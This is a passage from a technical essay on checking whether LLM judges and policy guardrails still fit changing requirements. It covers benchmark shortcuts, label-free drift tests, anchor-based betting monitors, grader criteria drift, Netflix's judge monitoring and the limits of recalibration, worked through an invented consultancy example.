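A good score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a guardrail used the policy. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, trained simple word-count models on several public benchmarks without showing them any policy. The models scored a violation higher than a permitted case above 90% of the time on SafePyramid and 98% of the time on DynaBench, a widely used set of custom policies. Guessing would give 50%. The wording of the cases alone therefore reveals most of the correct answers. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter guardrail for user-defined policies is 71.8% accurate on DynaBench, but that figure can't show whether its verdicts would change with the rules.

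Removing a rule is a better test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that violated a policy and deleted only the rules they violated, so that each text was acceptable under the remaining policy. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specially trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

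Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because DynaGuard is not a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. If the rates include texts that a model had already judged compliant before the deletion, they also make Qwen3-4B look better than it is, because it missed most violations under the full policy (its F1 was 26.9).

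To address the problem, Li and colleagues built a guardrail that must name the rule behind each "unsafe" verdict. When Sadhu and colleagues tested this guardrail, it named the correct rule 91% to 95% of the time. But it often kept its verdict when they replaced that rule with one permitting the same conduct. An editor who saw a rule cited beside a rejection could easily conclude that the rule had caused it, even when it had not.

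Sadhu and colleagues also built a test that pairs each of two rules with each of two cases, so a guardrail can't pass by reading only the case or only the rule. For example, one rule might require a company to delete customer records within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep them for at least a year. A company that deletes its records after 30 days complies with the first rule and violates the second, while a company that keeps them for 400 days does the reverse. A guardrail that always gives a case the same verdict under both rules therefore scores 50%. None of the fast detectors they tested handled this reliably, but step-by-step reasoning did, which fits Qwen3-4B's improvement from 64% to 82% when it reasoned first.

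## Detecting that an evaluator no longer fits the requirements

Tests with changing rules require a known correct verdict for every item. A gate in daily use receives unlabeled documents, and after a requirement change it keeps producing verdicts on them as before. The easiest check is to compare this month's documents and scores with those of an earlier period. The comparison can show that the documents have changed, but people have to read some of them to find out whether the verdicts are still right.

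### Comparing documents and scores without labels

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, treat the comparison as a two-sample test: do a batch of old items and a batch of new ones come from the same distribution? Whole images or documents contain too much detail to compare directly, so most of their methods first reduce each item to a few numbers. For a gate, the obvious number is its score. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then calculates

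$$Z = \sup_z \big|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\big|,$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of items that score $z$ or less. It finds the threshold at which the rejection rates of the two batches differ most. The invented gate with two cues rejected 61% of reports and 97.5% of memos, so $Z$ would be at least 0.365.

The researchers simulated shifts in two collections of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing images of one category. The best method overall tested the output probabilities of an ordinary classifier. The table shows how often it detected a shift.

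| New items available | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated shifts | 19% | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Shifts affecting 10% of items | 11% | 25% | 44% | 54% | 66% |
| Shifts affecting every item | 26% | 64% | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| Images of one category removed | 0% | 7% | 33% | 40% | 70% |

With 100 new items, the test missed about three-quarters of the shifts that affected one item in ten. If only a few writers at the consultancy tried short memos, the test could go months without raising an alarm.

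An alarm doesn't prove that anything is wrong, either. In one test, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The method detected the difference, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. The method even raised an alarm when comparing the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

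Rabanser and colleagues test whether a shift is harmful by training a second classifier to tell old items from new ones. A person then labels the items that this classifier most confidently classifies as new, and the researchers compare those labels with the original model's verdicts. They needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the items. At the consultancy, the second classifier would probably pick out the shortest memos, and an editor could read twenty of them in an afternoon.

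Another signal that needs no labels is the share of items about which the evaluator is unsure. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, found that tracking this share caused far fewer false alarms than tracking the items' features. It would have detected the invented gate's shift from reports to memos. If "unsure" means a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the share rises from 32% of reports to 50% of memos, because the gate gives 0.36 to memos with the content cue but no headings. But if the gate had relied more heavily on headings and given those memos 0.1, the share would have fallen from 21% to 2.5%, and the gate would have looked more certain about memos than about reports.

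Rejection rates are more informative when the firm calculates them separately for each length, format, office or topic. When only one document in ten is a memo, the invented gate's overall rate barely moves, even though the gate rejects nearly every memo. *Who Drifted* simulated a mild decline in quality on a single topic and monitored it with scores from a strong judge. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the decline, while one that pooled all topics never did, whether the judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. The firm has to choose the groups carefully, because each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm.

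### Why these checks can't establish a requirement change

A 97.5% rejection rate for memos is a good reason to read some of them, but it doesn't show that the gate is wrong. The first memos might be bad, since the writers are new to the format.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in $P(x)$ virtual drift and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ real drift. Every label-free check calculates some statistic $T(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ from the items. This includes checks on the gate's scores and rejection rates, because a fixed gate calculates those from the items too. If $P(x)$ stays the same, so does the distribution of $T$, however many correct verdicts have changed.

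*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this in two domains. When only the correct outcomes changed, its label-free measures did not change at all. The way the measures work guarantees this result, so the experiment illustrates the argument more than it adds to the evidence.

People use label-free detectors anyway because, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains, they assume that inputs and correct outcomes tend to change together. The assumption is reasonable for the consultancy, where writers would soon switch to memos. A detector would then raise an alarm, but it would raise the same alarm if the writers had become lazy and management still wanted ten-page reports. The documents and scores would be identical in both cases, but the gate's rejections would be correct only in the second. The detector would also be late. On the morning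 of the announcement, the data has not yet changed, because the queue still consists of ten-page reports, which the gate accepts and the new rule forbids.

When management announces a rule by email, the firm needs a way to check whether the gate complies with it, but doesn't need a statistical test to discover the rule. The firm also needs a way to notice when the editors' standard has changed without an announcement.

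### Re-scoring a fixed set of labeled items

Human labels also help explain why a judge's average score has fallen. Either the work has become worse or the judge has become stricter, perhaps because a supplier has updated the model. *Who Drifted* distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, which people label before monitoring begins. After every few new items, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their labels never change, so only a change in the judge can systematically change the result.

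Let $y(a)$ be the judge's current score for anchor $a$ and $h(a)$ the human label, both between 0 and 1. The method converts the difference to a gap between 0 and 1,

$$g = \frac{y(a) - h(a) + 1}{2},$$

so that 0.5 means agreement and a lower value means that the judge was harsher than the human. The baseline $q_0$ is the average gap over all anchors when monitoring begins.

The method then bets against the hypothesis that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each re-scoring by

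$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. This bet wins when the judge becomes harsher, and a second one with the sign reversed wins when it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the average gap is still $q_0$, so the average multiplier is 1 and no way of choosing the bets makes the wealth grow on average.

A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that such a wealth reaches a level $\beta$ at any time with a probability of at most $1/\beta$. With $R$ criteria and two directions there are $2R$ bets, and the method raises an alarm when any of them reaches $2R/\alpha$. Adding up the $2R$ probabilities gives

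$$P(\text{false alarm, ever}) \le 2R \cdot \frac{\alpha}{2R} = \alpha.$$

With five criteria and $\alpha = 0.1$, the alarm level is 100. Suppose the baseline is 0.50, the bet is 1, and a stricter judge always produces a gap of 0.42. Each re-scoring then multiplies the wealth by 1.08, so the wealth passes 100 after 60 re-scorings. If the judge re-scores one anchor for every five new items, this takes 300 new items. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth.

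The word "ever" distinguishes this guarantee from that of an ordinary test. *Who Drifted* describes the usual practice as a z-test at the 5% level, repeated whenever a new result arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of at least one, and a stream of 1,200 items with one anchor per five items produces 240 re-scorings. The table compares the methods on AI answers (HelpSteer2) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), with 60 simulated streams per condition. The third method, Page-Hinkley, is a classical change detector with a threshold set using extra streams without drift.

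| Method | False alarms without drift (answers / summaries) | Version change detected (answers / summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |

The version change replaced one Gemini model with another that scored slightly more leniently. The study's headline figure for the answers is 60 detections in 60 runs. Its table gives 97%, apparently because it excludes two alarms that came before the change. On the summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. These results depend on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 items, instead of 200 anchors and one per five, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

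### Deciding whether the work or the judge changed

A second betting process monitors the new items for falling quality. A judge that has become stricter can also trigger this alarm, so the method uses a guard window of $W$ items to distinguish the two causes. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the quality monitor does, or up to $W$ items after it. If the quality monitor raises an alarm and the anchors trigger none within the window, the method attributes the change to the work. With $W = 300$ and a quality alarm at item 700, the firm would wait until item 1,000 before concluding that the work had become worse.

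The version change was an easy test of this rule because a more lenient judge raises scores, and the quality monitor reacts only when scores fall. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores. In 120 runs on the answers, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 91 with a window of 50 items and in 110 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, it did so in all 120 runs with the 300-item window.

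In half of these runs, the quality of the work had also fallen. The method still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because a changed judge makes the quality alarm untrustworthy. A firm that got this verdict would have to repair the judge and then check the work again.

Too few anchors can be worse than none, because the quality monitor reacts to a change in the judge long before the anchors reveal it. With the smaller anchor set, a window of 50 and a large artificial shift, the method attributed the shift to the work in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

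### Anchors with outdated labels

These checks test whether the judge has changed, not whether it fits the current requirement. When management announces the two-page rule, neither the judge's score $y(a)$ for an old report nor the report's old label $h(a)$ changes. The gaps keep their old distribution, and a judge that still applies the old standard continues to agree with the anchors. The guarantee then keeps the chance of any alarm from the anchors below 10%, even though the firm now needs one.

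Updating the judge has the opposite effect. Suppose it receives the new rubric and correctly starts rejecting ten-page reports. The anchors still list those reports as acceptable, so the gap falls and the method accurately reports that the judge has changed. A team that treated every such alarm as a fault would undo the update. *Who Drifted* acknowledges that the labels must remain a valid reference and recommends refreshing them periodically, but leaves open how often.

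After a requirement change, the firm has to relabel its anchors, check how often the judge agrees with the new labels, and set a new baseline only once the agreement rate is acceptable. The check is necessary because the method measures changes from a baseline. If the firm calculates a new $q_0$ with the outdated judge, the baseline will already include the judge's errors under the new rule, and the monitor will again fail to flag them.

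### Labels that follow the requirement

The firm can avoid much of this by giving the requirement a version number and storing that number with every label and verdict. An agreement rate of 95% is then recorded as 95% under version 3, so anyone can see that it was never measured under version 4.

A program can do some of the relabeling by counting pages and marking every long report as unacceptable. Editors still have to read the short documents that the old standard rejected, since some lacked only a background chapter that is no longer required. After relabeling, an anchor set drawn from two years of reports would consist almost entirely of rejections, so it would provide almost no information about false rejections until the editors added good memos.

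The most useful anchors are items whose verdict should change. If a new requirement reverses 2% of verdicts, a random set of 200 anchors contains about four reversed ones, so an outdated evaluator's agreement falls by at most about two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. Given fifty items chosen because their verdicts reverse, the same evaluator would get nearly all of them wrong, and the problem would be obvious. Someone has to check these items by hand, as Bagaria and colleagues did with their reversed criteria, because an item whose correct verdict didn't reverse can't reveal an outdated evaluator.

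A classifier or reward model has no rubric to reverse, so the firm could instead test it on the same findings written up as a memo and as a ten-page report. Under the new requirements, the memo should pass and the report should fail. The test set also needs items whose correct verdict stays the same, such as a memo whose recommendation has no support. Otherwise, a gate that accepted every short document would pass the test.

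Anchors cover only the cases someone thought of, so editors should also read a random sample of new documents that the gate rejected. Firms seldom do this because the gate exists to save reading time. In the invented example, an editor reading a sample of 50 rejected documents would find about 12 good ones before the change and about 25 after it.

Such a sample also gives a precise estimate of the false rejection rate, the share of good memos that the gate rejects. The gate accepts 25 of 1,000 memos, 20 of them good, and rejects the other 975. If 49% of 50 sampled rejections are good, the 95% interval for all rejected memos runs from about 35% to 63%, or roughly 340 to 610 good memos. Including the 20 good memos it accepted, the false rejection rate is between 94% and 97%. This range is narrow because the gate accepts so few good memos that even a rough count of the good ones it rejects is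 enough to estimate the rate closely.

### How Netflix monitors its judges

Netflix collects new human labels every week instead of relying on frozen ones. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how a language model writes short explanations of why a member might enjoy a title, usually by comparing it with one they have watched. During a five-week experiment in the mobile app, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Three judges checked them, one for each compulsory criterion. (The criteria are confidential.)

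If any judge rejects an explanation, the system adds the judge's reason to the writing model's prompt, and the model writes a new version. After three failed retries, the system drops the explanation. More than 75% of explanations passed within that limit. In a test of four writing models on 1,000 explanations, the three stronger models achieved at least 80% of their possible improvement within three or four retries. The weakest model's pass rate was still below 50% after twelve.

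Kong and colleagues suggest that a lasting drop in the share of explanations that pass on the first attempt would point to a problem with the writing model, not the judge. But a judge that had become stricter would cause the same drop, so distinguishing the two requires human ratings.

The judges' rubrics started as guidelines that Netflix's writing experts wrote for human raters. The team then improved them using about 900 labeled explanations, of which 54% were failures, each with a rater's written reason. In every round, a judge grades the examples, and another model reads the judge's errors and rewrites the rubric. Rejecting an explanation correctly but for the wrong reason also counts as an error, because the wrong reason would mislead the writing model. A third model compares the judge's reasons with the raters', and its conclusions matched those of trained raters in 98.6% of 300 cases.

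The procedure keeps the rubric with the highest value of

$$s = 3\,\text{Spec} + \text{Rec} + \text{RA},$$

where Spec is the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, Rec is the share of good ones that it passes, and RA is the share of bad ones that it rejects for the right reason. Under these weights, two more percentage points of Spec make up for almost six points of additional false rejections. On one criterion, tuning did improve Spec at the expense of Rec. Netflix can afford this because its system rewrites a rejected explanation within the same loop, but at the consultancy a rejected memo may simply be lost.

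Using the reasons helped on two of the three criteria. On one of those two, a version of the procedure that used only the verdicts produced no improvement. On the third criterion, the original rubric already worked so well that neither version improved it much.

People rate a sample of about 300 explanations a week. The sample deliberately includes explanations that the system dropped, as well as those that passed at once or after revision. It favors newer titles, where problems are most likely to appear first. But if raters see only final versions, they can't catch a good first draft that a judge wrongly sent back for revision.

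At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides. The team then calculates each measure $M$ for the judge and for every rater, always against the majority verdict, and requires

$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean}\big(M(\text{raters})\big) - 2\,\text{sd}\big(M(\text{raters})\big).$$

Suppose three raters pass 88%, 92% and 96% of the explanations that the majority considers good. The mean is 92% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge has to pass at least 84%, which is two standard deviations below the mean. The team applies this rule to the whole sample and again to new titles alone.

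The band widens when raters disagree, so the judge isn't penalized for cases that people also find hard. This could be a weakness right after a requirement change, because raters who are still learning the new rule will disagree more, which would make the test more lenient just when the judge is most likely to be wrong. A standard deviation based on as few as three raters is also quite unstable.

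If the judge falls below the band on any measure, the team retunes its rubric on the enlarged set of labels. A person must approve the new rubric before the judge uses it, and the old one stays available. The judge never fell below the band during the experiment, so it never triggered a retuning. This is good evidence that the judge kept agreeing with the raters for five weeks, but the experiment didn't test how well the system would respond to a real change.

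Reading the explanations revealed problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some comparisons between stand-up specials relied on shared labels such as genre and ignored very different cultural settings, and some explanations met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurred, the experts revised the guidelines and retuned the judges. Raters and judges follow the same guidelines, so each revision applies to both.

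Because the raters and the judge follow the same guidelines, they can agree perfectly on the wrong standard when the guidelines are out of date, and the weekly ratings may not reveal the problem. Kong and colleagues don't mention relabeling older examples after a revision. Without relabeling, some of the labels used for tuning would contradict the new guidelines.

Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. The comparison group saw no explanations, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much the judges contributed.

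### Graders who revise their criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often don't know what they want before they start grading, though even careful relabeling assumes they do. The researchers asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a language model that extracted names of people and organizations from tweets. The practitioners graded the model's outputs as good or bad, and software used the grades to choose among possible checks.

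Grading changed the practitioners' criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike" until both forms appeared in the outputs. Another participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

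Early and late labels from the same person can therefore follow different standards, even within an hour. Consistent labels aren't necessarily better. In the last case, the grader labeled consistently but was following a rule they no longer believed in. The obvious remedy is to have people grade a first batch, write down their criteria and then grade that batch again. One participant thought everyone should have to review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria.

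The study was small, and the sessions were too short to show whether criteria settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because participants adapted their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and new outputs would prompt new revisions. They compare this to courts, which keep refining the law as new cases arrive. If the researchers are right, a new version of the writing model could change what graders consider acceptable without anyone at the firm deciding to change the requirement.

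In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 practitioners who were refining a language model's scores for résumés, essays and other texts, and who also discovered their criteria step by step. The researchers then built a tool that proposes criteria from the data, lets users record their own scores for individual items, and reports its accuracy on these items after each change. Users may well choose items because they disagree with the score, so this accuracy isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy on a random sample. *RubricCraft* (2026) instead keeps the judge fixed and looks for defects in the rubric, such as criteria that fail to distinguish between solutions.

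### Standards that rise unnoticed

People's standards can also change over months without any conscious revision. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters rated both responses as bad, instead of picking a winner, in 17.1% of votes, and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

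New voters don't explain the trend, since it was just as strong among people whose votes spanned at least a month (1.90 points a month). The recorded features of the prompts, such as language and difficulty, don't explain it either, since accounting for them reduced it only to 1.57 points a month. The data contain no prompt text, so harder questions may still explain part of the trend. The data also can't show whether voters wanted better answers or just noticed more flaws.

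Comparisons were much more stable during 2024, when voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the beginning. A reward model trained on comparisons should therefore be less affected by this kind of drift than a gate trained on two years of "accept" and "reject" verdicts. If those verdicts drifted as fast as votes on Chatbot Arena, the share of outright rejections would rise by about 20 percentage points in a year, but editors who follow written guidelines may well drift less than anonymous volunteers.

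Chen and colleagues used the same data to measure the drift. For each model, they estimated each month's change in strictness from all the pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on that model. This correction reduced the average trend across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The consultancy could do something similar by regularly mixing a few old reports, without their labels, into the new documents its editors grade. As in the anchor method, the items stay fixed, but the editors rather than the judge re-grade them.

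A few repeated items won't be enough to detect a change, because individual grades are noisy. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them it would return. The two ratings agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). One person's rating would have to change by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale for the change to clearly exceed the noise.

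The unchanged idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points between the two rounds, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study can't establish that standards moved. It does show how easily a small shift could be mistaken for progress. Between rounds, the researchers tuned a language model to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. This improvement disappeared once they corrected for the unchanged idea's larger gain.

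Even if the consultancy's editors have become stricter, someone still has to decide whether the gate should adopt their new standard. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results under both a fixed standard and the current one. To do that, the firm would need to keep the old labels when it adds new ones.

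## What recalibration can and cannot repair

Once the consultancy knows that its gate no longer fits, the easiest repair is recalibration. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only where the threshold lies, what probability a score stands for, or what total the firm calculates from the verdicts. Recalibration is quick and often needs few labels, but it works only if the old scores still separate the cases that the firm now needs to tell apart.

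### Moving the threshold

The invented gate with two cues is a best case for recalibration. It gives memos with the content cue but no headings a score of 0.36, below its threshold of 0.5, although 80% of them are good. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 lets these memos through, which raises the share of good memos accepted from 4% to 81% and the share of bad memos accepted from 1% to 24%. Precision falls only slightly, from 80% to 77%.

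To find the new threshold, the firm needs grades for memos that the gate rejected. If editors graded a random 100 of them, about 49 would score 0.36, and 39 of those would be good. Another 49 would score 0.03, and only 10 of those would be good. The new threshold therefore fairly clearly belongs between 0.03 and 0.36.

If the firm still wrote some long reports, using the same threshold for them would raise the share of bad reports that the gate accepts from 6% to 44%. The firm would need separate thresholds for memos and reports. Multilingual evaluators have a similar problem. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that scores depend systematically on the language of the text, so filtering by a single threshold can produce very different acceptance rates across languages.

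After a base-rate shift, the firm can calculate the new threshold without labeling any new reports if it knows the new share of good ones. Suppose the team leader's screening raises that share from 50% to 80%. The odds that a random report is good rise from 1 to 4, so by Bayes' rule each report's odds are four times what the gate calculates. For a report with only the content cue, the odds rise from 4/7 to 16/7, and the probability that it is good rises from 0.36 to 0.70. To keep accepting every report that is more likely good than bad, the firm should lower the threshold on the gate's calculated probability from 0.5 to 0.2.

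### When the order is wrong

Suppose management bans headings in memos, whatever else the memo contains. The gate still gives 0.43 to a memo with only headings and 0.36 to a memo with only the content cue. Any threshold low enough to accept memos with only the content cue therefore also accepts every memo with headings. About one accepted memo in ten breaks the rule if just 5% of memos have headings, and most accepted memos break it if most writers keep their headings.

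A more elaborate conversion of the scores has the same limit if it is monotone, meaning that a higher score never becomes a lower one. For a strictly increasing map $h$,

$$h(s_1) > h(s_2) \iff s_1 > s_2,$$

so a threshold on the converted scores accepts exactly the same items as some threshold on the original ones. The usual tools, such as rescaling, logistic curves and isotonic regression, are all monotone.

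Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the labels. Before the ban on headings, the shares of good memos at the gate's four scores (0.03, 0.36, 0.43 and 0.92) are 20%, 80%, 20% and 80%. The fitted function can't fall from 80% to 20%, so it merges the two middle groups and gives both a probability of 77%. Memos with only the content cue outnumber those with only headings by 19 to 1, so 77% is nearly right for the first group, where 80% are good, but far too high for the second, where 20% are.

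A non-monotone map could accept only scores around 0.36, which would work for the invented gate because each combination of cues has its own score. A real gate gives similar scores to items with many different combinations of features, and no function of the score can separate two items with the same score.

Recalibration can change the order of items only if it uses more information than the score. Subtracting a length curve can change the order because the correction also uses each item's length. *SAJA* has a language model grade an item on several dimensions in one call, then uses a small number of human labels to fit a small model that turns those grades into a human-like score. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) fits regression models to the judge's written reasons as well as its score. The consultancy could add a yes-or-no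 entry for headings and learn from newly labeled memos that headings now count against acceptance. It would then be training a small new evaluator on top of the old one and would need labels for every combination of features that matters.

Even then, the features have to measure the right thing. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend rescaling a judge's outputs when it disagrees with people on language tasks because of a calibration mismatch. On vision tasks, they found that judges measured a different construct from the human raters, which rescaling can't fix.

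### Correcting an estimated pass rate

Sometimes the firm needs only a total, such as the share of this month's reports that were good. The share that the gate accepts, $p$, mixes correct acceptances with mistaken ones:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the true share of good items. The sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good items that the gate accepts, and the specificity $q_0$ is the share of bad items that it rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

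$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The correction suits base-rate shift because such shift does not change $q_0$ and $q_1$. The gate with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepted about 78% of the reports that the team leader had screened. The formula gives the true share, $(0.78 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0.8$, without new labels.

With the two-cue gate and the switch to memos, the old error rates no longer hold. Its sensitivity on reports was 0.72 and its specificity 0.94, and it accepts 2.5% of memos. The formula gives

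$$\frac{0.025 + 0.94 - 1}{0.94 + 0.72 - 1} \approx -0.05,$$

or minus 5% good memos. The impossible figure is a useful warning. A gate that accepts 6% of bad items should accept at least about 6% of any large batch, so an acceptance rate of 2.5% shows that its error rates have changed. Software can easily hide the warning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a classifier of similar review comments, sets any estimate below zero to zero. That is a sensible convention while the error rates hold, since chance alone can push a tiny share below zero. The consultancy, however, would conclude that none of its memos were good.

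With the gate's true rates on memos, 0.04 and 0.99, the formula gives $0.015/0.03 = 0.5$, which is correct. But the firm would have to estimate those rates, and small errors in them change the result a lot. Among 100 bad memos that editors have labeled, the gate accepts one on average. If by chance it accepted none, the formula would give 0.63, and if it accepted two, 0.25.

The denominator causes this. It is called Youden's $J$, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use divides by $J^2$:

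$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of items judged and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labeled bad and good items. On memos, $J$ is 0.03. Even with unlimited judged items, the firm would need more than 5,000 labeled good memos and as many bad ones for a margin of 10 percentage points. Editors could get the same margin by grading 100 random memos and ignoring the gate.

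The correction is not especially efficient on the old reports either. With $J = 0.66$ and 100 labeled reports, half of them good, the margin of error is about 11 points. But the firm can reuse the same labels for every later batch, as long as the error rates stay the same.

That condition can fail even when the standard doesn't change. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler compared the two models using shared error rates, one comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. He recommends reporting $J$ for each model, which reduces the saving because it requires labeled answers from each.

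### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge to improve an estimate that people could have made without it. In PPI++, the version that Fiedler tests, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{lab}}).$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the share of labeled items that people accepted, $p_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of those items that the judge accepted, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share it accepted in the whole batch. If the labeled sample happens to be better than the batch, the judge will tend to accept a larger share of it, and the second term lowers the estimate. The method sets $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, so an uninformative judge gets little weight.

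With a random sample of labeled reports and a very large batch, the invented gate would remove 46% of the variance, almost as if editors had graded twice as many reports. On memos it would remove less than 1%, but the estimate would still be as reliable as one from the editors' grades alone. In Fiedler's simulations, too, PPI++ performed better with poor judges than the pass-rate correction did.

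However, the labeled sample has to resemble the batch. Suppose the firm used its original labels to estimate how many of the reports screened by the team leader people would accept. People had accepted 50% of the labeled reports and the gate had accepted 60%, but the gate accepts 78% of the screened reports. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68$, well below the true 0.80 that the pass-rate correction recovers. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for this reason.

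### Testing whether a calibration transfers

A firm can check an old score map before relying on it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a function $f$ that predicts the trusted label $Y$ from the judge's score $S$ and, if useful, other features $X$ such as length. For each new setting, people label a small sample, and the test asks whether the average error is zero:

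$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y - f(S,X)\big] = 0.$$

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new model, period or group of users.

They tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 supplied the trusted scores, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people. They fitted the map on answers by Llama 3.3 70B, then tested it on other sets of answers to the same prompts. It passed the test for a second set from the same model, for answers written under a different system prompt, and for answers by a larger Llama model. It failed for deliberately unhelpful answers, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

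The test would quickly show that the invented gate's scores are too low on average. Its probabilities average 0.22 over the memos, but half the memos are good, so the average error is 0.28. With 50 graded memos, the standard error would be about 0.06. Adding 0.28 to every score would be equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.22, which would accept the same memos as a threshold of 0.35. Landesberg and Narayan mention this kind of correction but prefer refitting the map or reporting no absolute figure, because adding a constant corrects only the average.

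Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because errors could cancel out. This could happen if a new rule made some rejected memos acceptable and an equal number of accepted reports unacceptable. The researchers suggest dividing the scores into ten bands and testing each, which would catch such a case if the memos and reports had different scores.

The same study compared its score map with the pass-rate correction on 9,999 pairs of answers. Using the full scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts made the confidence intervals nine times narrower, but the advantage disappeared under base-rate shift. Answer A won 51% of the test pairs. When it won 30% or 70% of the labeled pairs, the score map's estimates were off by 14 percentage points, while the pass-rate correction's bias stayed below 0.7 points.

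### Three ways a new judge can differ

Score maps are a common choice when a firm replaces its judge and wants to keep its old thresholds. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested in October 2026 how well they work. They describe a judge's score as

$$s(x) = g\big(w^{\top}z(x) + b\big),$$

where $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of item $x$ on each criterion, $w$ weights them, $b$ is an offset and $g$ is an increasing function that produces the final number. A new version can change the scores in three ways:

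- **Origin:** $b$ changes. All scores move up or down and the items keep their order, so a monotone map can convert old scores to new ones.
- **Order:** $w$ changes. Some items overtake others, and no monotone map can reproduce the new order.
- **Resolution:** $g$ becomes flat. Different items get the same score, and a map has nothing left to work with.

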